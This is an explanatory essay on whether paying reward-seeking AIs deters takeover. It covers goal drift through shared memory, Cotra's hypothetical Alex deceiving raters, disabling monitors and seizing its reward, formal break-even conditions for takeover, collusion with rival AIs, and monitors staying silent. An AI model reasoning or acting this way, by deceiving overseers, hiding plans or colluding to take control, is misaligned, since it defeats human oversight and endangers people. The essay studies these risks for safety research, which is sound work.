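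The goal then spreads to other copies. They may share memory files, message channels or a codebase, and a copy with a long-term goal has a reason to leave messages in all of them to recruit help. A copy that wants only its current reward has much less reason to care what later copies want, so it does little to resist. Mallen's example of a trait spreading similarly is the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

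Even if the first step happens only once in a million tasks, there is about a 63% chance that it happens at least once at a company that runs a million tasks. The second step is harder to estimate. Copies that share no memory start from the same weights, so a new goal would disappear with the copy that had it. Mallen therefore recommends restricting how AIs communicate and repeating checks on their motives throughout deployment. He also notes that if a reward-seeker secretly launched an unmonitored copy of itself, the copy would probably conclude that nobody was going to train it, and it is unclear why it would then help the original.

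Payment might slow this process down by giving the AI less reason to question what it wants. But according to Redwood Research, satisfaction could speed it up in influence-seekers. Once developers have deployed such an AI and it can't gain much more influence in the near term, a small concern about its influence in later years may become its strongest remaining motive.

The new goal matters to anyone paying the AI. If the AI goes from wanting reward today to wanting reward always, it can still accept the same payment, but it now wants a permanent guarantee. It may have no further use for the reward if its new goal is about the outside world.

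A more optimistic view appears in the discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay that predicts an AI's motives by asking which ones would lead training and developers to select it. On this view, a fitness-seeker will more likely than not behave in deployment much as it did in training, and its wants will probably stay limited in time and resources. But *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out the effects of reflection, one of the main sources of drift in Mallen's argument.

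### Testing for drift

Researchers could test parts of Mallen's argument. He suggests training models to be reward-seekers and then showing them strong evidence that they are not in training, or giving them very ambitious tasks. To study how goals spread, he proposes letting testers control a small fraction of an AI's actions and try to cause a safety failure elsewhere in the system. In the usual version of such tests, the testers control all of the AI's actions.

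Researchers could also measure directly how far ahead a model cares by offering it a choice between a higher score now and a higher score for a later copy. They would repeat the offer after the model had worked for weeks with a shared memory. If the model became more willing to wait, and went back to its old choices when researchers erased the memory, that would be good evidence of drift through shared memory. Stable choices across many long and difficult deployments would be evidence against such drift.

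A small number of stable deployments would not rule out rare cases of drift. If researchers saw no drift in 3,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that ran a million similar tasks could see about a thousand cases.

The tests also become less reliable if the drift has already happened, because an AI that has started to care about the future may choose the immediate score to avoid suspicion. Such an AI could also be harder to correct. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list Apollo Research published in July 2026, begins with the question of whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align. According to the list, the case that it does is strongest for models that please their overseers now in order to accomplish something else later.

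## When would a paid reward-seeker still gain by taking over?

An AI that pleases its overseers only until it can do without them will look well behaved while they stay in control. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* described a scenario in which standard training methods produce such an AI, even if it wants nothing but reward, and it takes over. Mallen retold the story in 2026 with developers who pay the AI, which gives it much less reason to take over, at least for a while.

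### Punishment and patience

In Cotra's hypothetical scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, using human ratings and automatic measures of performance. She assumes that Magma builds the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training can produce a model capable of defeating humanity, and that Magma takes only basic precautions against a takeover. She doesn't claim that all these assumptions are true, but she thinks a takeover is more likely than not if they are.

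By the end of training, Alex can carry out long plans and understands how people decide its reward. It has also learned that being honest can lower its reward, because the people rating it are sometimes wrong. Cotra points out that such a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would have scored better by hiding what it knew about the solar system. Alex therefore tells people what they want to hear and passes every safety test.

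Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to work on research. The copies design better chips and software, which let Magma run more copies, and more capable ones. Cotra compares the researchers trying to keep up to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that has happened since. The researchers can no longer judge individual decisions, so they base rewards on whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

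Suppose Magma catches a copy of Alex disabling a monitoring system to hide flaws in its work. Magma gives the copy a large negative reward and trains Alex against similar behaviour. Alex could then stop deceiving people, or deceive them only when they are unlikely to notice. Training tends to favour the second response, because undetected deception still earns extra reward. After enough rounds, Magma stops seeing misbehaviour. Mallen calls this a ratchet. Magma could shut Alex down instead, but it expects a competitor to release something similar.

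Magma could never punish a quick and complete coup, because Alex would control the rewards by then. Alex might seize the data centre and edit the stored reward number, or take the people who enter that number hostage. Either way, it would have to defend what it had taken. Cotra expects Alex to try this once its chances of success are high enough that a takeover offers more expected reward than continuing to please people.

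Magma can't remove the temptation by always giving Alex the maximum reward. As Cotra points out, training would then stop improving Alex, because better work would no longer get more reward. People would also sometimes give less than the maximum by mistake.

### Alex with a payment

In Mallen's version, from his satiation essay for Redwood Research, the developers tell Alex they intend to satisfy the wants that take little to satisfy. Alex believes them and says what it wants. Experiments confirm that it wants the training program to compute an update with a reward of 1, and that it doesn't care whether anyone uses the updated weights. Once this is guaranteed, Alex would accept at most a 1% risk of losing it.

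The developers compute such an update after every task, as long as they have not caught Alex undermining their control. They add a small bonus for good work. Because the payment doesn't change the deployed model, giving Alex full marks no longer interferes with improving it. But the developers need some other signal if they want to keep training Alex on its research.

Cotra's Alex has a reason to hide what it wants because Magma would train against it, whereas Mallen's Alex gets paid for what it wants. Mallen's Alex also has something to lose on every task and could gain at most a slightly higher reward by subverting the developers.

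Alex might still do better by taking over, even in the convenient case Mallen has chosen. Mallen acknowledges that what Alex wants is implausibly specific, and he notes that Cotra's story leaves it unclear how much it would take to satisfy Alex. He also assumes the developers have moderate evidence, from audits and earlier deployments, that Alex has no larger ambitions.

### The break-even chance of success

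Let full reward be worth 1 to Alex. Let both a failed takeover and a broken promise be worth 0. If Alex cooperates, the developers promise it a share s of full reward, and its credence that they will pay is c. Cooperation is then worth

c × s + (1 − c) × 0 = cs

If Alex attempts a takeover, it gets full reward with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the attempt is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

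Alex therefore gains by taking over when

p > cs

Mallen gives the same condition in words. His payment procedure uses a satiation fraction of 0.99, which is the share s. In the earlier example, the developers paid 0.996 and the neutral outcome was 0.6. If we rescale so that the neutral outcome counts as 0, the payment is worth (0.996 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.99.

| Share granted (s) | Credence that developers pay (c) | Takeover pays if p is above |
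|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The first row could describe Cotra's Alex, although she gives no figures. Alex trusts Magma completely, but it gets so little of what it wants that it would gain by attempting a takeover with a one in three chance of success. An AI that gets 99% of what it wants and mostly trusts the developers would need about a 94% chance. If it thinks the developers are as likely to cheat it as to pay, the same offer deters it only while its chance of success is below about 50%.

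Once s is 0.99, a larger payment barely raises the threshold. In the last row, raising s to 1 would move the threshold from 0.495 to 0.5, while raising c from 0.5 to 0.95 would move it to 0.94.

Forethought finds a similar condition for AIs that want money but value each extra dollar less than the last. In its example, an AI has a 50% chance of taking over and thinks people are 51% likely to pay what they promise. It would cooperate for about $394. With the same formula, an AI that was 90% sure of payment would cooperate for about $81. If it were 49% sure, no sum would be enough, because a takeover would be more likely to succeed than the payment would be to arrive.

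On paper, a threat could do the same job as a payment. If a failed takeover cost Alex L instead of leaving it with 0, it would need

p > (cs + L) / (1 + L)

With cs at 0.3 and L at 1, the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.65. With L at 9, it rises to 0.93, without the developers paying anything extra. But this assumes p is fixed. In Cotra's story, Magma punishes Alex by training against the misconduct it catches, which makes Alex better at hiding its plans and so increases p. Withholding a payment from a deployed AI doesn't require updating its weights, so it need not teach the AI to hide. If developers then train against the misconduct, the AI again gets better at hiding and p rises, whether or not they pay.

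Alex may also get more than 0 if developers break their promise. Suppose developers who stopped paying would still give Alex ordinary scores worth 0.3 on this scale. With s at 0.99 and c at 0.5, cooperation would be worth 0.495 + 0.15, and the threshold would be about 0.65 instead of 0.50. An AI therefore has less reason to rebel if it expects decent treatment even when developers break the deal.

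### Keeping the reward after winning

Mallen's rule treats a successful takeover as the end of Alex's worries. But a rival AI might attack, or the data centre might fail with nobody left to repair it. The following extension is not Mallen's, and its numbers are only illustrations. Let k be the probability that the reward stays secure after a successful takeover, for as long as the AI cares about it. Taking over is then worth p × k, and the AI gains by it when

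pk > cs

Suppose k is 0.9, so that even certain victory would be worth only 0.9. An AI with s at 0.99 and c at 0.95 would never gain by taking over, because cooperation is worth 0.94. With c at 0.5, it would gain only if p, its chance of winning, were above 0.55 instead of 0.50. The underpaid Alex, with cs at 0.3, would gain only if p were above one third.

Neither option guarantees the AI's reward, since cooperating means relying on people to keep providing it, and taking over means surviving the attempt and then relying on itself. When people already grant nearly everything the AI wants, s is close to 1 and the choice depends on whether people or the AI would more reliably maintain the reward. An AI could therefore think people fairly unreliable and still cooperate, because it expected to do no better alone.

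This comparison depends on how long the AI wants the reward to last. Suppose s is 0.99 and a takeover would cut the yearly risk of losing the reward from 1% to 0.1%. An AI that wants the reward to last a year needs at least a 98% chance of success to gain by taking over. With equally trustworthy developers, an AI that wants it to last a century needs only about 40%, because over that time c falls to 0.37 while k falls only to 0.90.

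In a model of when an AI would confront people, Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that nothing threatens the AI afterwards. In effect, p and k are both 1. The AI discounts later rewards, and while people stay in control they have some chance at each step of shutting it down permanently. The earlier formula for an impatient AI therefore also gives the value of cooperating, which is about 50 if the reward is 1 a step, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1%. Taking over has a one-off cost C and is worth

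−C + γ / (1 − γ) = 99 − C

The AI would take over unless trying meant losing almost 49 steps' worth of reward. Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI will confront people unless strong alignment or institutional measures prevent it.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover is certain to succeed. If the attempt itself loses the AI no reward but failure leaves it with nothing, the same AI gains from trying only if its chance of success is above 51%. If people cut the risk of shutdown to 0.1% a step, cooperating is worth about 91, and the chance must be above 92%. The AI is no better aligned in the second case, because its goals are the same.

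Copies that attempt a takeover together also risk being reported by one another. Redwood Research expects a reward-seeking copy to report another readily if this earns it a reward, which should lower p. A copy whose episode ends before the takeover finishes must also rely on the winners to reward it, so its k depends partly on how far it trusts other AIs. Redwood Research still expects sufficiently capable copies to find some way to work together.

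Mallen's earlier essay for Redwood Research raises a more speculative possibility. An AI that cares about future reward might expect later AIs to take over and reward everyone who helped them. It could then act much like a schemer, even though nobody had offered it anything yet. It would be weighing the developers' payment against the reward it expected from those later AIs.

### What greater capability changes

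As AIs become more capable, p should rise. In Cotra's story, the copies improve their own hardware and software and write almost all the code that runs the data centre. They could show the researchers impressive records unrelated to what is happening there. The researchers would find it harder to notice or stop a takeover plan.

Greater capability may raise k too, since the AI would depend less on human engineers after a takeover. But k might stay low if several companies had equally capable AIs, because an AI that took over would face rivals improving as fast as it was.

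People can do little to keep up with this through payment. With s at 0.99, even complete trust would raise the threshold only from 0.94 to 0.99. The table compares the underpaid Alex (cs of 0.30) with the paid one (cs of 0.94) at three levels of capability, using invented values of p and k.

| Capability | p | k | Value of takeover (pk) | Underpaid Alex | Paid Alex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | cooperates | cooperates |
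| High | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | takes over | cooperates |
| Overwhelming | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | takes over | takes over |

Payment changes the decision only in the middle row, which is why Mallen says that satiation does not scale indefinitely. He finds it somewhat implausible that a vastly superhuman AI would be content to stay under its developers' control unless it was already mostly aligned with them. He hopes payment will keep earlier AIs cooperative long enough to get through the most dangerous period.

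Mallen's rule compares the two options at a single moment, but an AI that cares about the future could accept its payments now and take over once p was high enough. In Saklakov's model the AI gains nothing by waiting, since success is certain from the start and every delay risks a shutdown. If p is rising, waiting can be the better plan. A well-paid AI would lose little by waiting, and developers might wrongly conclude that the payments had satisfied it. An AI that cares only about its current episode can't wait like this.

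Paying an AI could still be valuable early in its training. Forethought points out that even an AI that will later be extremely powerful has less power then. It may suspect that its training run will fail, that monitors are watching it, or that an apparent chance to take over is a test. People could pay it at that stage to reveal its misalignment or help with safety research. Forethought adds that a deal is possible even with an AI that expects a takeover to succeed, if it thinks it is even more likely to be paid.

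These probabilities are the AI's own estimates, and it could be wrong. Mallen worries that a fairly weak AI might attempt a takeover because it overestimated its chances. Suppose the paid Alex thought its chance was 96% when it was really 40%, and assumed that k was 1. Its estimate would exceed the threshold of 0.94, so it would rebel. It would probably fail, but it could do a great deal of damage first. A larger payment wouldn't help, because s is already close to 1. Convincing the AI that its chances were poor would help, for instance by showing it how often monitors caught similar attempts in tests.

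A small scruple about disempowering people can restrain an AI that is already nearly sure of its reward, and it could also restrain a paid one. If p and k both reached 1, the underpaid Alex would gain 0.70 by taking over and the paid Alex only 0.06, so a scruple worth slightly more than 0.06 would stop the paid Alex.

Cotra doubts that scruples would stop Alex from taking over. She argues that people under the near-total control of a group that didn't share their values wouldn't need to be psychopaths to rise up. An AI that let people stay fully in charge would remind her of a hostage with Stockholm syndrome. This argument is stronger for an AI whose developers withhold what it wants than for one that receives 99% of it. But a paid AI would still be under the same control, and it might object to that for reasons unrelated to reward.

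### When reward is only part of what the AI wants

Mallen's AI that is 90% reward-seeking could have a desire for long-term power as its other 10%. One way to read these percentages is as shares of the value that the AI places on getting everything it wants. Complete success for its ambition would then be worth 0.1, and full reward would be worth 0.9. If cooperation does nothing for the ambition, and k is 1, the AI gains by taking over when

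p > 0.9 × cs

With s at 0.99 and c at 0.95, this AI's threshold is 0.85, compared with 0.94 for a pure reward-seeker. With s at 0.3 and complete trust, this AI's threshold would be 0.27, so paying it still makes an open takeover much less attractive.

Mallen is nevertheless wary of paying it, and acts smaller than a takeover show why. Suppose the AI could quietly sabotage a piece of work and so raise its ambition's chance of success by 5 percentage points. That gain is worth 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to it, but it loses its payment if the developers catch it. The paid AI would take the risk only if the chance of getting caught was below about 0.6%, while the underpaid AI would accept a chance of up to about 1.8%. Where developers can check the work reasonably well, payment makes the AI more careful.

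In safety research that nobody can check, the chance of getting caught may be close to zero for both, and payment would mainly give the AI's ambition more influence. In his essay for Redwood Research, Mallen credits his colleague Buck Shlegeris with a similar point about governments. Feeding people usually makes a country more stable, but if they fundamentally oppose the regime, it also gives them more time and energy to organise a rebellion.

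Lukas Finnveden, who also supplied Mallen's dog analogy, considers a group of AIs whose wants are evenly divided. Half of what they value is easy to satisfy. The other half grows in proportion to their share of the universe's resources. If people meet the easy half and give them nothing else, cooperation is worth 0.5 and the AIs need better than even odds to rebel. If people also give them a fraction X of all resources, they need

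p > 0.5 + 0.5X

An extra payment of 1% of the universe would raise the threshold from 50% to 50.5%. For AIs that wanted only resources, it would raise the threshold from 0 to 1%, which is a bigger change but only prevents attempts that would almost certainly have failed. Suppose the AIs' chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The payment would then reduce the overall chance of a successful takeover by about 0.25 percentage points for the AIs with mixed wants, and by only 0.005 points for those that wanted only resources. Finnveden acknowledges that this assumption makes the payment look more effective in the mixed case than it probably is, since real chances of success probably cluster near 0 and near 100%.

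*Can the AI be satisfied*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, would class Finnveden's AIs as insatiable, because a single unlimited want is enough to give an AI a use for all the resources in the universe. This seems right as a claim about what the AIs would like, since those in Finnveden's example would always welcome another galaxy.

That doesn't mean they would rebel. With a 40% chance of success, they would do better to cooperate, because if they failed they would lose the half of their wants that people already satisfy. The claim becomes decisive when success is nearly certain. With a 99% chance of success they would take over, and people could raise the threshold that high only by giving them about 98% of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with superintelligent AI, and Mallen also thinks payment would probably fail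 for such AI.

The example also depends on these AIs valuing all the resources in the universe only as much as their wants that are cheap to satisfy. Suppose instead that an AI valued each star it controlled at a thousandth of a full reward. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would be worth 100 million full rewards to it. Even if it already had its full reward, a one in 50 million chance of seizing the galaxy would be enough to make it rebel. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion would then apply to quite weak AIs as well. The decision whether to pay an AI with mixed motives therefore depends less on whether one of its wants is insatiable than on how much that want could ever be worth to it compared with the reward.

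Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an AI that wants only to have a particular car painted red. It could spend endless energy checking that the car was red and building defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. People can paint the car for almost nothing, so s is close to 1, and the AI has to decide who would guard the car better. It would rebel if pk were greater than c. Wanting more certainty isn't enough by itself to make rebelling worthwhile, because a takeover that might fail could leave the AI less certain than before.

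If the AI did win, it might treat people harshly even though its goal was modest. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the AI could see people as a threat even if they clearly had no interest in competing with it for resources, because they might build a rival superintelligence that would compete. The AI could raise k by preventing people from building one.

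## Who can promise future reward credibly?

An AI deciding whether to cooperate has to estimate how likely its developers are to deliver the promised reward. Most of what it knows comes from them, because they choose its training data, write its instructions and control what it can look up. They also regularly lie to it to test whether it is safe, inventing companies, emails and opportunities to misbehave, then watching what it does. A model that knows this has good reason to suspect that a generous offer is another test.

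A reward-seeking AI may also doubt that developers made past payments. If developers pay it by updating a copy that they then delete, nothing in the deployed model records the payment. Later copies can rely only on the developers' statements or on logs that the developers could have edited. In his satiation essay for Redwood Research, Mallen says an AI could reasonably suspect developers of planting any of its beliefs, including the belief that they paid. He expects training to remove extreme suspicion, because a model that doubts everything gets little done, but considerable doubt could remain.

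### Promises that are easier to keep than to fake

Lukas Finnveden replies that small promises are often easier to keep than to fake. If a company offers an AI a small favour, it can make the real arrangements and show the AI the resulting emails and recordings. Faking the offer would mean inventing convincing versions of all this material, which is more work if the AI is fairly good at spotting forgeries. The reverse may hold for large promises, since forging the paperwork for a billion-dollar fund could be easier than raising the money.

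A forged log entry for a reward of 1 looks the same as a real one and costs about as much, so a company would save almost nothing by forging it and would have no financial motive to cheat. Researchers do have a motive to make false offers, because they want to learn what the AI would do. But they could learn the same thing and still deliver the reward, and Mallen asks them to follow through even in experiments.

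Finnveden also argues that an AI able to threaten a takeover can probably check whether developers' promises are true. If developers could make the AI believe anything they liked, they could probably prevent it from taking over. An AI that can see through their deceptions can use the same ability to recognise a true promise. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, likewise separates making a reward real from giving the AI evidence of it. He is fairly optimistic that developers can provide the evidence if the reward is real, because the AI's skill at finding the truth then helps them.

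This seems right as a general tendency, but an AI might find a hole in the monitoring software by reading the code and still not know whether the company has set aside money for future payments. Giving it more accurate information so that it can trust an offer could also help it plan a takeover.

### Payment today and payment for ever

How much the AI has to check depends on how long the promise runs. Developers control the grader throughout a short task, and Carlsmith expects that companies can deliver most such short-term rewards. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that people can verifiably complete in the near term, instead of trying to make their long-term commitments more believable.

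Short promises also let developers build a record of keeping their word. Redwood Research's essay on the risks from fitness-seekers suggests that developers always describe the reward truthfully in a trusted part of the prompt, so that the model learns in training to believe what it reads there. A developer might earn this trust in training and then exploit it in deployment. Mallen doubts that the deception would work for long, because AIs doing important research will probably keep learning on the job, even if only through shared notes, and would discover it.

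Developers would have to keep a permanent promise even after they stop needing the AI's trust. Mallen says this gives an AI reason to doubt them, since they might then see no further point in setting a good example. He thinks they would still have other reasons to keep the promise. One could be that the AI's replacement may read about how they treated its predecessor. But that reason lasts only while they expect to need another AI's trust.

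*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, a deliberately one-sided memo, gives further reasons to expect people to pay AIs once the dangerous period is over. Payment would cost a very rich civilisation little, many people would think it morally right, and many of those who made the promise might still be alive. The memo concedes that people might no longer want to honour the promise by then, or that a faction might have seized power and be unwilling to pay. Its reasons support a single large payment better than an endless yearly reward, because the people who made the promise could make one payment in their lifetimes but would have to leave later rewards to others.

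### What can a company bind?

A company's managers can commit themselves more easily than they can commit their successors, because a new board can cancel a policy at its first meeting. If the management changes every ten years and each new team has a 95% chance of keeping the promise, the promise has about a 60% chance of lasting a century. A contract is harder to cancel, but someone must be able to enforce it. A firm that buys the whole company would normally take on its contracts, while one that buys only the computers in a bankruptcy sale might not. A government could override any of these commitments by banning the payments or ordering the company to delete the model.

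Companies' record of keeping promises to people is some guide to what an AI should expect. *Artificial Guarantees*, a collection by the campaign group ControlAI, lists inconsistent statements, shifting positions and broken promises by major AI companies and their leaders. The group was looking for failures, so its list doesn't show how often companies keep their word. But these companies changed course even though journalists, employees and customers could object, and an AI would usually have less power to object than any of them.

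Managers may make a safety commitment sincerely and still drop it when a competitor moves ahead or money runs short. This is a serious problem for an AI that wants permanent reward, because even if the present managers are clearly honest, their honesty is weak evidence of what the company will do under pressure in twenty years.

People have made few promises to AIs and have not kept all of them. Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs*, from Redwood Research, discusses two experiments. In one, Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal in return for revealing its misalignment, and he kept his main commitments. The prompt still contained false statements about how Anthropic trained the model, although a model welfare lead explained the real situation when Claude asked for more information. In the other, researchers made an offer to "sleeper agents", models they had trained to hide a harmful behaviour,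 and did not keep it when a model confessed.

Mallen's payment to Claude also differed slightly from what he had offered, because the money went to a different charity from the one Claude named. The sum is trivial, but an AI that wanted an update with a reward of 1 and got only a log entry would have a similar complaint. Developers have to deliver exactly what they promised, even when the difference seems unimportant to them.

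### Rules for telling the truth

Finnveden proposes that companies choose a piece of text and use it only when telling an AI the truth. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops this into rules for an imaginary company. The company may not intentionally deceive a model in any statement between two reserved markers. Only designated administrators can use the markers, and software removes them from other people's messages. A compliance officer reviews every use and publishes a report each quarter. The company also tries to include its records of the policy in the training data, without filtering out violations, so that later models can judge how well it has followed the rules.

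The draft allows two exceptions. The markers may appear beside false statements in pretraining text, because that text may include public arguments about the policy. The company may also test a model with lies between the markers if it has trained that model not to rely on the markers. Developers may therefore have to choose between a model they can test with every kind of deception and a model that can trust them.

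Without the markers, the company can still run most fictional tests, but it isn't allowed to make a false offer of cooperation to a model that doesn't know about the policy. For example, this protects an AI when researchers have led it to believe that it belongs to another company.

People often suggest using cryptography to let an AI confirm who sent a message. Finnveden knows of no cryptographic method that a language model could carry out in its own processing, so the model would have to rely on an outside tool, which developers could tamper with.

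An honesty policy makes it less likely that an offer is an experiment or a trick by a user. It gives much less protection against the company later changing its mind. A manager who sincerely promises permanent reward has not lied if her successor stops providing it ten years later. Forethought's draft doesn't specify how the company could change the policy, although it strongly recommends that a real policy do so. The draft states an intention to compensate AIs harmed by helping people, but makes no firm commitment.

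### Stored weights, outside funds and legal rights

Forethought also proposes that the company save the weights of every model it deploys, unless the model asks it not to. Finnveden would ideally keep the models' prompts as well, so that people with better tools could later work out which AIs had helped them. Saving the weights prevents the model from being lost before anyone can reward it, but someone must still want to reward it and have the computers to do so. Finnveden notes that later compensation is no use to an AI that only cares about the next year.

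An outside fund could protect the payments from the company's financial problems. One suggestion in the discussion of Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) is a foundation whose mission is to pay AIs what people have promised them. The AI would then mainly have to trust the foundation instead of the company. If the company went bankrupt or its new managers wanted the money back, the foundation could keep paying. The AI could still go unpaid if the foundation's trustees abandoned the mission or a government seized its funds.

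Money alone isn't enough to reward a reward-seeker, though. If the AI wants an update with a reward of 1, the foundation needs a copy of the weights, the training program and suitable computers. A company may be unwilling to hand such valuable and potentially dangerous property to outsiders. Other wants would be easier to meet. Finnveden imagines AIs that want their original data centre to stay undisturbed and go on recording high rewards for ever. A foundation could arrange this by buying the building and paying for its electricity and repairs.

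One participant in the same discussion came to think that AIs would trust offers mostly because particular people habitually keep their promises, and less because of legal or cryptographic mechanisms. This is plausible for a deal that lasts a few years, but an AI that wants its reward for centuries has to care about institutions, because the people it trusts will die.

Legal rights would let someone challenge a broken promise. Forethought's draft notes that no law protects AIs from fraud. If an AI could own property and make contracts, a representative could sue on its behalf if the company stopped paying, and a firm that bought the company might inherit the debt. Carlsmith notes that legal protections can make cooperation more attractive even if every AI receives them, because those protections would probably be worth little after an AI takeover.

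These rights would reduce the risk that a company cheats, but not the risk that a legislature repeals them or a court refuses to apply them. They would also protect AIs with much larger ambitions. Redwood Research presents satiation as a smaller step than legal autonomy, partly because satiation doesn't give ambitious AIs a right to outcompete people in the economy.

A company could combine all these measures, since they guard against different failures. Even then, people could end the payments through their governments.

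### Offers from rivals

If developers can provide a reward using few resources, so can a spy who controls the company's computers or another AI that has taken them over. In Mallen's account of how ambitious goals spread, one copy of an AI trying to recruit the others could promise reward to every copy that helped it take power. The promise would probably be believable if the AIs seemed capable of winning, because providing the reward would take so little of the winner's resources.

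Carlsmith warns that offers from a group of rebellious AIs could start a "bidding war" with people. This could become expensive if the AI being courted wants resources. If it seeks reward, the bidding ends once both sides have offered the maximum reward, and the AI then has to judge which side is more likely to deliver it.

It may not have to choose between them. An AI that helps a rival secretly can hope to collect from both. Suppose one full reward is all it wants, and it thinks developers are 95% likely to pay and the rival 50% likely, independently of each other. If it refuses the rival, its chance of being paid is 95%. If it helps and nobody finds out, the chance that at least one of them pays is

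1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975

If developers catch it, they stop paying and it has only the rival's 50%. With a probability q of getting caught, it gains by helping when

0.975(1 − q) + 0.5q > 0.95

so it would help only if q were below about 5%. Now suppose it also thinks developers are only 50% likely to pay. Helping in secret gives it a 75% chance of reward, and getting caught leaves it with 50%, which is no worse than if it had refused. It would help the rival unless it was certain to get caught.

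This supports Mallen's view that satiation is an important defence against manipulation. A rival has almost nothing to offer an AI that already expects nearly everything it wants. But if the AI doesn't believe it will be paid, it has little to lose by accepting a rival's offer.

A reward-seeking AI used as a monitor would normally report another AI's misbehaviour, but Redwood Research notes that it might keep quiet if it expected the other AI to win and reward it afterwards.

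### Rewards from whoever wins

Mallen suggests that an AI might help a rival that has never contacted it, because whoever ends up in power could use a tiny share of their resources to reward the AIs that helped them get there. He calls this threat plausible but quite uncertain.

The winner could go through old records and assign a high reward to every action that had helped. This would influence an AI that cares what reward its action gets, however late, but not one that wants its score by the end of the task.

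The simulation version of the argument, which Mallen calls "anthropic capture", could work on this AI too. The winner would simulate the AI's original decision many times, each with a copy of the AI, and reward the copies that chose to help. If the AI facing the real decision expects this and can't distinguish the simulation from reality, it has to consider that it may be one of the copies. Suppose it expects 99 simulated copies for every real AI and thinks it is equally likely to be any of them. It would then be 99% sure that the future winner controls its reward and that the reward will come at the end of the present task.

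This argument works only if the AI takes the possibility seriously and considers itself equally likely to be each copy. The winner must also have the model's weights, or be able to reconstruct them, and think the simulations are worth running. Different winners might reward opposite choices, so if the AI thought developers and a rival were equally likely to win and to run such simulations, the two incentives would roughly cancel out. The danger for developers is that the AI expects them to lose, or to win but not run the simulations.

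People could also promise to simulate an AI many times at the moment when it has to choose whether to betray them, as *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* suggests. The AI would then think its choice was less likely to cause a real takeover.

The memo also gives a reason to doubt that a future AI would reward its helpers. People have a motive to promise reward because the promise can change what an AI does today, but an AI that had already won would get nothing more from those who helped it. A present-day AI also knows little about which AI might win or how the winner would make decisions. Mallen's argument could still hold if rewarding helpers takes so few resources that some winner might do it anyway. Even a small chance of such a reward might sway an AI that expected nothing from its developers, but it would be a poor reason to risk an almost certain reward from them.

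Mallen expects distant incentives to matter most when the stakes are high, for example when an AI is guarding against a takeover. Many parties would want to influence its decision then, and the AI might also be suspicious, having learned in training to look for signs of a test. In his satiation essay, he describes a desire for reward that distant parties can influence as hard to satisfy, because developers have little control over what happens far away or far in the future.

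### Mallen's proposed remedies

Mallen's main remedy is to reward the AI reliably and make it seem likely and desirable that developers will stay in control. Developers could also exaggerate their chances of staying in control, but he thinks this would probably have bad side effects, such as making the AI's strategic advice worse. He would consider it mainly for copies that monitor other AIs. Even there, exaggerating could damage the trust needed for the rewards to work.

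He also suggests training AIs to respond only to their developers' incentives. In one proposal, developers train several copies of a model in situations that look identical, but with reward functions written by different people. They deploy only the copy trained on their own reward function and make sure the AI knows about this arrangement. Developers could also state the rule in the document that describes how they want the model to behave, or give the model practice at refusing outside offers.

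Finally, developers could look for signs in an AI's written reasoning or internal activity that it is thinking about rewards other people might offer it. They could then reject its answer or train it not to reason this way. Rejecting the answer seems safer, since Cotra's story shows how training against bad behaviour can teach an AI to hide it. These remedies are only outlines, and an AI that had begun to take distant rewards seriously might hide its interest in them.

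### Are rivals more believable than developers?

Finnveden thinks people and rebellious AIs start from a similar position, since both find it hard to make promises that an AI can trust. But developers can reward an AI now, while a rebellious AI that needs help to take control usually has to ask the AI it recruits to wait. Developers can also publish their commitments, set money aside and build a record of keeping their promises.

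Developers can also make hostile offers less believable. Finnveden thinks it is reasonable for companies to test AIs with fake offers that appear to come from criminals or foreign adversaries, though he wants the companies' own offers to be honest. An AI that knew about these tests would have reason to doubt real offers from these groups. He asks companies not to fake offers from well-meaning outsiders, such as someone who wants to give an AI less reason to rebel.

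When payment depends on who wins a struggle for power, the AI also has to consider how much difference its own help would make. We can simplify a condition in *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs* for a reward-seeker that doesn't care who is in charge. It should side with people when

w × c > v × r

Let w be the chance that people stay in power if the AI helps them, and v the chance that the rival wins if the AI helps the rival. Let c and r be the AI's credences that people and the rival, respectively, would pay. An early AI might put w at 0.9 and v at 0.11, because its help hardly matters. Even if c is only 0.5 and r is 1, siding with people is worth cw = 0.45 and siding with the rival is worth rv = 0.11. A more powerful AI might put both w and v at 0.6, and its choice would depend only on which side it trusted more to pay.

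More capable AIs may also be better at trusting one another. According to the memo, they could understand each other's decisions because of their similar training, make deals in secret, and perhaps rewrite their own code so that others could verify their promises. People have no comparable way to bind their future selves. But the reward-seeker would still have to make sure that the rival would run the inspected code after winning, and that nobody else would defeat the rival later.

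Developers should usually be more believable than their rivals when they promise a reward at the end of the current task, as long as they control the grader and have a good record of giving the rewards they promise. Their advantage is smaller if the AI wants to be rewarded forever, because developers want to remain free to stop. A rival AI that could prove it would never stop might then be more believable, even if it had never rewarded anyone before.

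## Are reward-seekers easier to pay off than AIs with goals about the outside world?

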